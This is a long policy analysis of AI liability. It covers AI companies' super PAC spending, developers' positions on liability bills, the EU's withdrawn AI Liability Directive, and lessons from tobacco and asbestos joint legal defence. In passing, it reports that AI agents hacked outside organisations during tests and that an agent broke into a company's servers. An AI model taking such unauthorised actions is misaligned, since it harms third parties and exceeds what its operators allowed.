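The companies' leaders have also spent money in elections against each other's allies. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as it doesn't give them money or coordinate with their campaigns.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised about $125 million that year and opposes AI rules it regards as burdensome. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. By May 2026, Andreessen Horowitz had contributed $115.5 million, more than any other donor in the midterms, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Transformer, though not all of it went to Leading the Future.

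Public First Action supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the group in February 2026, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in July, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Anthropic's $20 million was company money, whereas Brockman gave his own. Lehane has said he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way", and OpenAI publicly distanced itself from Leading the Future in May.

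In September 2025, Meta started its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, to back candidates in state races. That fits Bombardini and Trebbi's finding that firms with distinctive products often lobby alone, though Meta may just have wanted to control how its money was spent.

Both main groups have supported politicians in both parties, and their alliances are not clear-cut. Leading the Future spent almost $1 million on Ritchie Torres of New York and hundreds of thousands on Rob Menendez of New Jersey, both Democrats, while also endorsing House Republicans. Public First Action gave $500,000 to a committee opposing Saikat Chakrabarti, who was running against Wiener for Congress in San Francisco. Garry Tan, whose company, Y Combinator, had campaigned against SB 1047, also backed that committee.

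The groups don't correspond neatly to positions on liability either. After the Illinois House passed SB 315, Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, announced its support for the bill. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, had opposed it. Campaign spending is evidence of which legislators donors want, but only weak evidence of what they think an injured person should have to prove.

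In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They also won the attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which may matter more for liability because attorneys general have been bringing cases against AI companies under existing law. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. Neither main super PAC can easily take credit for the result, since both supported candidates from both parties and voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party. The new majority makes it easier for Trahan to advance her version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte.

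### Each developer's position

In the table, "silent" means the company has no known public position. A silent company may still have lobbied in private, and its trade associations may have taken a side.

| Developer | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 3444 (Illinois shield) | SB 315 (Illinois audits) | AI LEAD Act, RISE Act, Hawley's plan, CLAIM Act | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
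| OpenAI | Opposed | Supported, then disavowed the shield | Supported | Silent | Requested it in 2025; now sees state laws as a bridge to a national standard |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Supported | Silent | Opposed, unless the federal law matches its own proposal |
| Google | Opposed | Silent | Silent; Chamber of Progress opposed | Silent | No explicit position |
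| Meta | Opposed | Silent | Silent | Silent | No position listed by Pielemeier and colleagues |
| xAI | Silent; Musk personally in favour | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

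## Did joint lobbying kill the EU's AI Liability Directive?

On 29 January 2025, twelve trade associations urged the European Union to withdraw a proposed law on liability for AI. Thirteen days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, listed the proposal for withdrawal. Several other pressures pushed the Commission the same way, and some began before the associations published their statement, so joint lobbying may not fully explain what looks like its most complete win so far against an AI liability rule.

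### What the proposal would have changed

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022. Member states must write a directive's rules into their own law. This one covered claims that do not arise from a contract. It left each country to decide when someone is liable, which is usually when they were at fault, and changed only how claimants could prove their case.

*When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes the directive's two main tools. Under Article 3, a court could order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claimant presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. (High-risk is a category in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI safety, and includes AI used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure.) The court would have to protect trade secrets. If the company refused, the court would presume that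 it had breached the relevant duty of care unless it could show otherwise.

Under Article 4, a claimant who had proved fault could ask the court to presume that the fault had led to the AI's output. The company could rebut this presumption too. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that for systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove.

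If Ruth Alder lived in Austria, she would still have had to prove under the directive that leaving the medication filter off was careless. If she proved that, the court might have presumed that the missing filter caused the wrong answer, which is one of the hardest things for her to show. But a general chat assistant may not count as high-risk. If it didn't, she couldn't have used the disclosure rule, and the judge could have presumed causation only after agreeing that it was too difficult to prove.

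These were modest changes. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to its *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file. The proposal also excluded harm caused by a human who made the final decision on an AI's advice, so a patient whose doctor followed a bad recommendation might have got no help from it.

### The directive that did pass

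On the same day in 2022, the Commission proposed a revision of the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The revision entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers software and AI systems, including cloud-based ones. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), it also lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances.

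Ruth would probably prefer this directive, since she could claim for her injury without proving carelessness. The developer might reply that a wrong answer is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. Kroet (2025) reported in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* that the Parliament's research service had also warned in a study that large language models might fall outside product liability law.

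The AI Liability Directive mattered more to people whose losses the product directive does not cover. If a hiring tool rejects a woman because of her ethnicity, for example, she has suffered no bodily injury, property damage or loss of data. The product directive also excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used for business. People with these kinds of loss have to rely on national law, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal would have given them.

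### Twelve associations and their case

MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025) has twelve signatories from several industries. Five represent digital companies: BSA, CCIA's European arm, ITI, DOT Europe and the French group AFNUM. MedTech Europe speaks for medical device makers, EFPIA for drug companies, APPLiA for home appliance makers and Orgalim for engineering firms. The other three are general business groups: the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and two national groups, SPCR from Czechia and ZPP from Poland.

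No frontier developer signed in its own name. Google belonged to CCIA, and OpenAI had joined BSA six months earlier, but membership doesn't show that either company asked for the statement. The medical and engineering groups had their own reasons to sign, because many of their members put AI into products that the AI Act treats as high-risk.

The associations' best argument was that the revised product directive had been in force for seven weeks and no country had tested it, so legislators should see how it worked before adding anything. Andreas Schwab, a centre-right German member of the European Parliament (MEP), made a similar point about the AI Act and suggested looking again in two years.

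The associations supported this with weak evidence. In a footnote, they said the Parliament's research service had confirmed that there was no evidence of a clear legal gap. But by their own summary, the service had found the Commission's impact assessment unclear about how the proposal fitted with other initiatives such as the product directive. That criticism of the assessment leaves open whether a gap exists. The associations also did not mention the service's September 2024 study, which proposed extending the AI directive to general-purpose AI and other software.

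They also argued that the AI Act, data protection law and national liability rules already covered AI. Axel Voss, the German MEP who was steering the proposal through Parliament, replied that the AI Act tries to prevent harm, while liability deals with harm that has already happened. In April 2025 he and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, told the Commission in a letter that negotiators had dropped safeguards from the act on the promise that the liability directive would provide them.

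Another objection was that the directive would disrupt contracts that divide liability along a supply chain. The directive dealt with claims outside contracts, so a supplier and its customer could still have agreed which of them would pay for a judgment. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, sees such contracts as part of the problem. He warns in CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* that a start-up adapting a large company's model may have to accept terms that make the start-up liable for any harm.

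Finally, the associations said that more rules would make Europe less competitive. Several MEPs disagreed, as did consumer groups, which had welcomed the proposal. Benifei said that common rules would give businesses a level playing field, and Nannini argues that 27 national regimes burden small European companies more than large American ones. CCIA tells American legislators that fifty state regimes are unworkable, but in Brussels it asked for 27 national regimes to stay as they were. Even under the directive, though, member states could have kept rules that favoured claimants more, and companies would still have needed a lawyer in each country.

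### From announcement to withdrawal

In its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February, the Commission said it was dropping the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". It was willing to keep the proposal if Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, committed to serious work on it over the next year.

A week later, the political groups' coordinators on Parliament's Internal Market Committee agreed to keep pushing for the directive. But on 20 May the committee itself rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal in July and published the formal notice on 6 October.

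Parliament could still have challenged the withdrawal at the EU's Court of Justice. On 3 December its Legal Affairs Committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against doing so, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributed the result to firm opposition from the centre-right and to progressives who didn't want to damage another lawsuit.

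### Who or what killed it?

Voss blamed the industry, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "Big Tech firms are terrified" of being held accountable. He thought the Commission had given in to them. The Commission had just dropped a proposal he had worked on for years, and he offered the IAPP no evidence beyond the companies' motive. The timing gives his claim some support. On 21 January he was still inviting public comments and publishing a calendar that ran into 2026, and Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was defending it in public on the day his colleagues dropped it. So the decision was either made late or known to few people. A late decision would fit lobbying in January, but it would fit American pressure just as well.

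National governments' doubts are older and better documented. In October 2024, according to Nannini, France told the Council that it saw no justification for the proposal and feared it could backfire. Austria, Belgium and Czechia also had reservations. The disclosure rule caused the most argument because several countries had nothing like it in their procedural law. Even governments that liked the aim, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, found the text too complex. Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave Parliament the same explanation in October 2026, citing "a big reluctance by the Council", according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

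This doesn't prove deadlock. Blocking a law of this kind takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Belgium, Czechia and Austria have about 100 million of its 450 million people, or 22%, so they would have needed a large ally such as Germany. Legislators had also had little time to reach a deadlock, because they had suspended work on the directive until they finished the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated text only in July 2024. Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, wanted to continue. The Commission's statement that there was "no foreseeable agreement" was a forecast, and it had some freedom in making it.

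The Commission may have used that freedom because it wanted to simplify EU law. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* reports that it withdrew a regulation on patents at the same time and for the same stated reason, although Parliament had already agreed its position on that one. A campaign against AI liability can't explain the patents decision. But lobbying and simplification overlap as explanations for the directive's withdrawal, because the associations built their case on the Commission's own simplification plans and on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Business groups may well have helped to shape that agenda.

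The overlap with the product directive can't explain much of the withdrawal on its own, since the Commission had designed the two as a pair. But it did make the AI proposal easier to drop once the product directive had passed.

American pressure is the explanation with the most striking timing. On 11 February, the day the Commission adopted its programme, Vice President JD Vance attacked AI regulation at the Paris summit. Datta and Hartmann (2025) linked the two events in their headline, *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*. The speech can hardly have changed a programme adopted the same day, but private pressure beforehand could have. Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist MEP, pointed to a meeting between Vance and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and went to court in July 2025 to obtain the Commission's documents.

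The Commission would probably have withdrawn the proposal even without the trade associations' joint statement. Governments' doubts had probably made the proposal vulnerable, and the simplification drive gave the Commission a motive to drop it. The statement gave the Commission political cover. It asked policymakers to "support the withdrawal", which may mean that the idea was already circulating in Brussels.

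That leaves open what lobbyists did before January. AFNUM and SPCR come from France and Czechia, two of the sceptical countries. If they had already persuaded their ministries, lobbying caused some of the governments' reluctance. Nobody seems to have established whether they did. The following records would help to distinguish the effect of lobbying from the governments' own doubts.

| Explanation | Record that would support it |
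|---|---|
| The January statement | Drafts of the work programme that list the directive for withdrawal only after 29 January |
| Earlier lobbying of governments | Notes of meetings between national associations and ministries before October 2024, and association wording in the governments' comments |
| Reluctant governments | Council notes showing enough opponents to block the text |
| Simplification | An instruction to departments, dated before the statement, to nominate proposals for withdrawal |
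| Overlap with the product directive | Legal advice within the Commission that the second directive had become unnecessary |
| US pressure | Notes of contacts with US officials before 11 February that mention the directive |

The dated drafts would be the most useful, because a draft from December 2024 that already listed the directive would rule out both the January statement and the Paris summit as the main cause.

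### Has waiting worked?

The associations asked for time to test the product liability directive, and that test has barely begun. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted an implementing law, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. In late October Spain was still at an early stage. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, though the responsible department said it would be on time.

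The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 or are substantially changed after that date, so the first judgments are probably years away. Schwab's two years end in February 2027, about two months after the new rules start to apply. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which he also wanted to see in practice, now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

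Italy has adopted its own rules in a decree in force since 30 September 2026. The decree gives people harmed by AI a right to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the company's insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Italy had earlier told the Council that it had no comparable disclosure procedure. A company selling the same AI system in Italy and Austria now faces different rules of proof in each country, as critics of the withdrawal had predicted.

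A new EU liability law for AI is under discussion, but the Commission hasn't proposed one. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests, Voss, Benifei, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara called for an AI Liability Act, according to *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*, a Vietnam News Agency report carried by Báo Mới. Supporters want the act to address harm done while a company is still training or testing a model.

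Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that the AI Act was enough. A week later, the parties in von der Leyen's majority split over the question in Parliament. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish MEP from the same centre-right group as Voss, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated his own framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and compares that framework to the liability act. If OpenAI backed such a law in Brussels, it would be at odds with BSA and ITI, two trade associations it belongs to, which signed the 2025 statement.

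## Why did joint legal defence last in tobacco and fail in asbestos?

American cigarette makers fought smokers' lawsuits together from the 1950s until 1996, and none of them paid to settle a case in that time. Asbestos producers and their insurers set up a joint body to handle claims in 1985 and closed it in 1988. Both industries had sold products that killed large numbers of people and could afford good lawyers. But the cigarette makers refused to pay anyone, so they had only legal costs to divide, while the asbestos companies had agreed to pay and had to decide who owed how much.

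### How the cigarette makers organised

In December 1953, as newspapers reported evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met and hired a public relations firm. According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), they agreed from the start that none of them would present its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's. This was an agreement on business conduct, and it worked against smokers because a company with a better filter had promised not to say so. The companies later broke the promise by selling low-tar brands to smokers who were worried about their health.

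On 4 January 1954 tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. It promised to protect smokers' health and support disinterested research. It also treated the link between smoking and cancer as an open question, a position the industry kept for more than forty years. Smokers had begun to sue by that summer. Liggett, the sixth large manufacturer, joined the joint effort later.

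Two organisations did most of the tobacco companies' joint public work. The Tobacco Institute, founded in 1958, issued press releases. It also trained company representatives in the industry's message at its "College of Tobacco Knowledge" (Kessler, 2006, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*). The Council for Tobacco Research, which began in 1954 under another name, paid for scientific studies. Company executives sat on both boards.

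In a 1972 memo to the Tobacco Institute's president, Fred Panzer of the Institute called the industry's approach a "holding strategy" that created doubt about the health charge without actually denying it, according to a passage reproduced by SourceWatch. Doubt was useful in court as well as in advertising, because claimants had to prove that cigarettes had caused their illness.

The companies' lawyers had their own forum, the Committee of Counsel. According to SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Committee of Counsel*, a page on a campaigners' wiki, the members' chief lawyers sat on it with lawyers from three large outside firms. Lawyers also chose the research council's "special projects", which bypassed the board of scientists that reviewed its ordinary grants. The D.C. Circuit wrote that these projects were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for use in litigation. A court ruling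 that PBS published mentions two assignments, one to refute misleading statements in anti-smoking propaganda and one to collect predictions that had not come true.

A lawyer who heard of a pathologist with doubts about the cancer statistics could arrange funding for his research and later call him as an expert witness. If the results were unhelpful, the lawyer could try to keep them confidential as part of a legal defence.

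The companies also made suing them very expensive. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, the first such award after more than thirty years of lawsuits. An appeals court overturned it, the Supreme Court allowed part of the case to continue in 1992, and the family then dropped the case. In an internal memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds credited the company's victories to making its opponents spend all their money.

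A hypothetical example shows why this worked. Suppose a smoker has a 5% chance of winning $1 million, and her lawyer keeps a third of any award. His expected fee is about $17,000. If the defendants' motions and depositions push his costs to $1 million, no sensible lawyer will take the case. The companies might spend $3 million defending a claim worth $50,000 on average, but settling would cost them more if news of it attracted over sixty similar claims that also settled for $50,000 each. Galanter's repeat player reasons in this way. The companies also had large cigarette sales to protect, which the Los Angeles Times (1994) put at $45.3 billion a year.

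### Advocacy, joint defence and fraud

The federal government sued nine manufacturers and the two associations in September 1999 under a racketeering statute. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury and ruled in August 2006 that the defendants had run a scheme to defraud smokers, in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. The appeals court upheld most of her ruling.

Much of what the companies had done together was lawful, and much of the rest was fraud.

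| What the companies did together | How the law treats it |
|---|---|
| Asked Congress and agencies for lighter rules | Ordinary advocacy, unless it rests on deliberate lies |
| Shared lawyers, documents and expert witnesses | Ordinary joint defence |
| Refused to settle and spent heavily on each case | Lawful if each company decided for itself |
| Agreed not to compete on safety | An agreement on business conduct, and evidence of the scheme |
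| Denied dangers that their own research had confirmed | Fraud |
| Presented research that they controlled as independent | Fraud |
| Sold low-tar cigarettes as healthier while knowing that smokers inhaled more to compensate | Fraud |

The tobacco companies committed fraud because they denied in their advertisements a danger they acknowledged in their own documents. Arguing honestly that a study was weak would not have been fraud. They also made many of the false statements to smokers rather than to legislators, so petitioning immunity didn't cover those statements.

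Tobacco industry lawyers met to plan a defence, which is normal, but they also directed research. This let the companies claim legal confidentiality for work that scientists would normally publish. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quoted Kessler as writing that industry lawyers had "played an absolutely central role" in the fraudulent schemes.

The penalty was mild for such a long fraud. Courts held that the racketeering statute allowed the government to stop future violations but not to take the profits from past ones. In 2000, Kessler had also dismissed the government's claims for past medical costs. The ruling required the companies to stop misleading smokers, but it came 52 years after the Frank Statement. In purely financial terms, the industry might still have considered the strategy worthwhile.

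### How the tobacco defence broke

In 1994 Merrell Williams, a former paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, leaked thousands of pages of the company's papers. They reached Congress, newspapers and the University of California, which put them online the next year. In one paper from 1963, the company's chief lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. Shortly before the leak became public, the heads of the tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they believed it wasn't.

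Mississippi sued in May 1994 to recover what it had spent treating poor smokers, and most other states followed. Juries had tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke, but a state had made no such choice. The companies also couldn't exhaust a state as easily as they had the Cipollones' lawyers, especially when several private firms shared the cost of a case in return for part of the winnings.

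Liggett, which had only about 2% of the market, was the first to leave the joint defence. In March 1996 it settled with five states and with lawyers for a proposed class of smokers. A year later it settled with 22 states, admitted that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, and agreed to hand over documents. It paid mainly with a share of its future profits, which were small. Defending a lawsuit costs a company with 2% of the market almost as much as it costs one with 40%, so Liggett was paying heavily to protect sales that mostly belonged to its rivals.

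Liggett's owner, Bennett LeBow, had another motive for settling. He was trying to win control of the board of R.J. Reynolds' parent company and hoped to offer its shareholders a similar escape from litigation. A company may therefore leave a joint defence for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the claims.

The other companies went to court to keep shared papers secret, arguing that Liggett alone couldn't give up a protection that belonged to all of them. The *Joint Defense Privilege Log for Liggett Joint Defense/Common Interest Privileged Documents* shows the kind of document they wanted to protect, such as a June 1981 letter in which a Reynolds lawyer reported on a meeting of the Committee of Counsel and suggested subjects for the committee to discuss. The log lists three kinds of legal protection claimed for the letter.

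Liggett sought dismissal from the racketeering case on the ground that it had withdrawn from the conspiracy, but the court refused in April 2004, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. Judge Kessler later exempted Liggett from the restrictions she imposed on the other manufacturers in 2006.

Liggett probably sped up a collapse of the joint defence that had already begun. By the time it settled, the leaked papers had been public for two years and several states had sued. In June 1997 the remaining companies agreed to pay $368.5 billion in return for federal limits on lawsuits, but the bill to carry out the deal failed in the Senate a year later. Meanwhile they settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota. The Minnesota suit alone produced more than 20 million pages of documents.

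In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. They promised to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and agreed to dissolve the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research. The appeals court later dropped the two bodies from the racketeering case because they no longer existed and so could not be restrained. The agreement didn't stop individual smokers from suing.

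After refusing to pay for forty years, the tobacco companies divided a very large bill among themselves using a simple formula. Each company's yearly payments depended mainly on how many cigarettes it was currently selling. Each could pass the cost on to smokers, and the largest companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once.

### How the asbestos companies shared their bills

The asbestos companies' legal position had weakened significantly before they cooperated. In 1973 a federal appeals court held several of them strictly liable for failing to warn an insulation worker. In 1977 claimants' lawyers obtained letters from the 1930s in which executives of two rival companies agreed that the less publicity asbestos disease got, the better for them. Johns-Manville, the biggest producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims it expected.

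The remaining asbestos producers were paying lawyers to fight their insurers as well as the claimants. Most policies covered one year at a time, and a worker might breathe in fibres in 1950 and fall ill in 1980, so each insurer could argue that a different year's policy should pay.

In June 1985, 34 producers and 16 insurers signed the Wellington Agreement, named after the former Yale law dean who had mediated it. According to its opening clauses, reproduced on CapEdge, the agreement was meant to end the disputes over insurance and pay valid claims at a reasonable cost. It created the Asbestos Claims Facility, a non-profit organisation that would settle, pay or defend every asbestos claim against its members. Producers and insurers had equal numbers of seats on the Facility's board, according to the copy of the agreement on Law Insider.

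The Facility acted as a single defendant, making each claimant one offer on behalf of all the producers. It charged each producer a fixed percentage, based mainly on that producer's record in earlier claims, even if the claimant had never touched its product. The producer then drew on its insurance, under coverage rules that the insurers had accepted, and paid for any uninsured years itself. Members no longer had to pay thirty sets of lawyers to argue about whose asbestos had caused an illness.

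The weakness was that each producer paid a fixed percentage. Suppose the Facility has three producers and settles 1,000 claims a year for $60,000 each, or $60 million in total. A pays 50%, B 30% and C 20%, so C pays $12 million. Later, most new claims come from workplaces that rarely used C's product. C works out that on its own it would face only 100 claims a year, each costing $40,000 to settle and $20,000 in legal fees, or $6 million in total.

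| | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in the Facility | $30m | $18m | $12m |
| C leaves | $35m | $21m | $6m |

C halves its costs by leaving the Facility. Claimants now collect $4 million from C directly, so the Facility pays them $56 million instead of $60 million, but only A and B share that cost. If B could defend itself for $20 million, leaving becomes cheaper for B than staying once C has gone, though it wasn't before. One badly set percentage can therefore drive out a member whose own percentage was fair.

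The Asbestos Claims Facility broke up because several large producers thought their shares of the costs were too high for the claims then coming in, and some wanted to fight more cases in court. As they left, the remaining members' shares grew, and the Facility closed in October 1988. The insurers had half of the board but couldn't hold the Facility together. Producers and insurers often wanted different things, since a settlement that saved a producer legal fees could make an insurer pay sooner.

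### The successor and the trust fund

About twenty producers formed a replacement, the Center for Claims Resolution. Their founding agreement (copy on Law Insider) changed the terms among the producers but left parts of their relationship with the insurers under the old agreement. The group was still very mixed. The list of companies in a later court case, published by Leagle, includes the drug maker Pfizer, the car-parts maker Dana, US Gypsum, Union Carbide and the insulation company Shook & Fletcher.

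In 1993 the Center tried to settle both existing and future claims through a class action covering people exposed to its members' asbestos. Business Insurance's *High court rejects class formed for asbestos deal* (1997) quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote that the class could have included hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. Trial Lawyers for Public Justice objected that the deal would extinguish the claims of people who hadn't yet fallen ill and couldn't yet sue for a future disease.

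The Supreme Court rejected the settlement in *Amchem* in June 1997. It held that the class failed the federal rules for class actions because its members had too little in common and their interests conflicted. People who were already sick wanted large payments immediately, while people who had only been exposed needed a fund that would still have money decades later. The variety of asbestos products and illnesses, which had made it hard for the defendants to stay together, also prevented the claimants from settling as one group.

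The companies later got part of what they wanted through the states. According to *An Experiment in Law Reform*, most states with heavy asbestos caseloads adopted the settlement's central feature, deferring claims by people who weren't yet impaired. The Center stopped dividing settlement costs among its members in 2001. By then bankruptcies had left some members' shares unpaid, and claimants were asking the solvent members to make up the difference.

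Litigation had also spread far beyond the original producers. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) told the Senate that the research organisation RAND now counted 8,400 defendants, with at least one in nearly every American industry. Insurers and reinsurers had paid about $23.5 billion by the end of 2001.

Large defendants therefore asked Congress to replace lawsuits with a national trust fund that would compensate victims without proof of fault. Liability Risk and Insurance's *US asbestos compensation fund deal* describes an early deal that set the total at $114 billion, with about $47 billion from insurers and $58 billion from manufacturers. By December 2005 the total was $140 billion over 27 years, according to Axiom (2005), a consultancy. Existing bankruptcy trusts would also pay in.

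The bill set each company's contribution by its size and its past spending on asbestos claims. A company whose insurers already covered most of its claims could owe the fund more than it expected to lose in court. Many smaller defendants and some insurers therefore lobbied against the bill, while several large manufacturers lobbied for it. In February 2006 its supporters won 58 of the 60 Senate votes they needed to overcome a budget objection. Companies' disagreements don't fully explain the defeat, because claimants' lawyers also opposed the bill and some senators feared that taxpayers would have to rescue the fund. But the bill was only two votes short, so it might well have passed if the industry had been united.

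### Which differences mattered?

| | Tobacco | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Six large manufacturers | 34 producers and 16 insurers in 1985, thousands of defendants later |
| Exposure | Similar products, the same few diseases | Insulation, brakes, gaskets and wallboard, with very different claims |
| Documents | Mostly secret until 1994 | Damaging letters public from 1977 |
| Insurers | Little visible role | Half of the Facility's board, and opponents of the producers over coverage |
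| Reward for leaving | Low until claimants seemed likely to win | High for any producer with too large a share |

Comparing two industries isn't enough to separate five possible causes, and the cigarette makers' repeated wins in court are a sixth. Changes over time within each industry provide more evidence. The number of cigarette makers and the similarity of their products hardly changed between 1954 and 1996, so those factors can help explain why the joint defence lasted but not why it broke down when it did. By 1996 the companies' internal documents were public, the states had sued, and a small company could expect to do better by settling than by fighting in court for another decade.

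In asbestos, members' quarrels over their percentage shares explain the Facility's closure after three years better than the damaging letters do, since the letters were already public when it opened. The number of members probably made the quarrels worse, because 34 producers had far more shares to renegotiate than four cigarette companies did in 1998.

Cigarette makers could also share the cost of liability more easily. They were still selling cigarettes and could pass the settlement on to future customers. Most asbestos producers had stopped selling asbestos, so they had to pay any further liability from their other businesses or insurance. A cost-sharing formula based on sales decades earlier was much easier to dispute than one based on current cigarette sales.

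### What carries over to AI developers

Five frontier developers can organise about as easily as six cigarette makers could. But the defendants in AI cases will often include businesses that use the models, such as Ruth Alder's home-care agency. If hospitals, banks and schools become regular defendants, the litigation will look more like asbestos litigation. The developers might still defend themselves jointly while treating their customers as opponents.

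AI developers face more varied claims than the cigarette makers did. One developer may face claims over teenagers' deaths, another over an agent that broke into a company's servers, and a third over an open model that a stranger altered. They still share an interest in some legal questions, such as whether a chatbot's answer is a product, and could fund expert witnesses or briefs on those questions without agreeing on anything else. Joint defence of that kind is common and doesn't need a formula for sharing damages.

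An agreement never to pay claims is easier to keep than an agreement to pay only those that deserve it, because each member can tell at once when another has broken it. The AI industry has no unbroken record of refusing to pay, as the cigarette makers had, because Anthropic, Google and Character.AI have already settled claims.

Documentary evidence favours AI claimants in some ways. Some states require large developers to publish safety plans, and many developers openly discuss the dangers of their models, so they would find it hard to maintain a united claim that the risks are an open question. Chat logs can also show what a model told a particular user, while smokers had no such record of each cigarette's effects. Still, the companies hold the internal tests and engineers' messages, and a developer might fail to preserve them, as Philip Morris did in the racketeering case. The court fined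 it $2.75 million because eleven executives had broken an order to preserve documents.

The tobacco case is also a warning about shared research. The tobacco industry's research council claimed independence while lawyers picked projects for use in court. The Frontier Model Forum is very different, because it names its members openly and supports work on safety. A joint AI body would resemble the council much more closely if developers' lawyers chose its studies and unfavourable results stayed private. An agreement not to advertise one model as safer than another would be worse still, because it would remove a reason to make models safer.

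State attorneys general could break a joint defence in AI as they did in tobacco. The eight who coordinated their suits against OpenAI can pool costs, as defendants do. But a state suing over harm to its residents may still have to show what a model did in particular cases, which may be harder than using statistics to estimate how much smoking added to the state's medical bills.

Insurance is the least certain comparison. The asbestos producers held decades of policies written before insurers understood the risk, so their insurers had to help pay for the settlements. AI is new enough that insurers can exclude it or limit their cover from the start. A developer without much insurance has more control over its defence but must pay any judgment itself, which could give a smaller developer a strong reason to settle early, as Liggett did.

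## How have industries won laws that protect them from lawsuits?

In 1997, cigarette makers asked Congress to limit lawsuits against them, and asbestos defendants later asked it for a trust fund. Both campaigns failed. Vaccine makers, nuclear power companies and gun makers did win liability shields, and pesticide and oil companies are campaigning for them now. A shield takes away a claim that an injured person would otherwise have, so it matters a great deal what the public gets in return. Vaccine makers and nuclear power companies gave up the most in exchange for their shields.

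### Vaccines

In the early 1980s many parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage in their children. The Supreme Court later wrote in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that such suits rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and that two of the three American makers left the market as a result. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

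Vaccine makers wanted relief from lawsuits, paediatricians feared a shortage, and a parents' group called Dissatisfied Parents Together wanted compensation that didn't take years in court. Congress gave each group something in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which President Ronald Reagan signed in November 1986 despite his doubts about the compensation programme.

Under the act, an injured person must first file a claim against the federal government, not the maker. Specialist judges decide the claim without a jury. If the injury is on an official list and began within the listed time, the judges presume that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant must prove causation, but she never has to prove that anyone was careless. She can recover medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The programme also pays her lawyer, even if she loses, as long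 as the claim was reasonable. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25.

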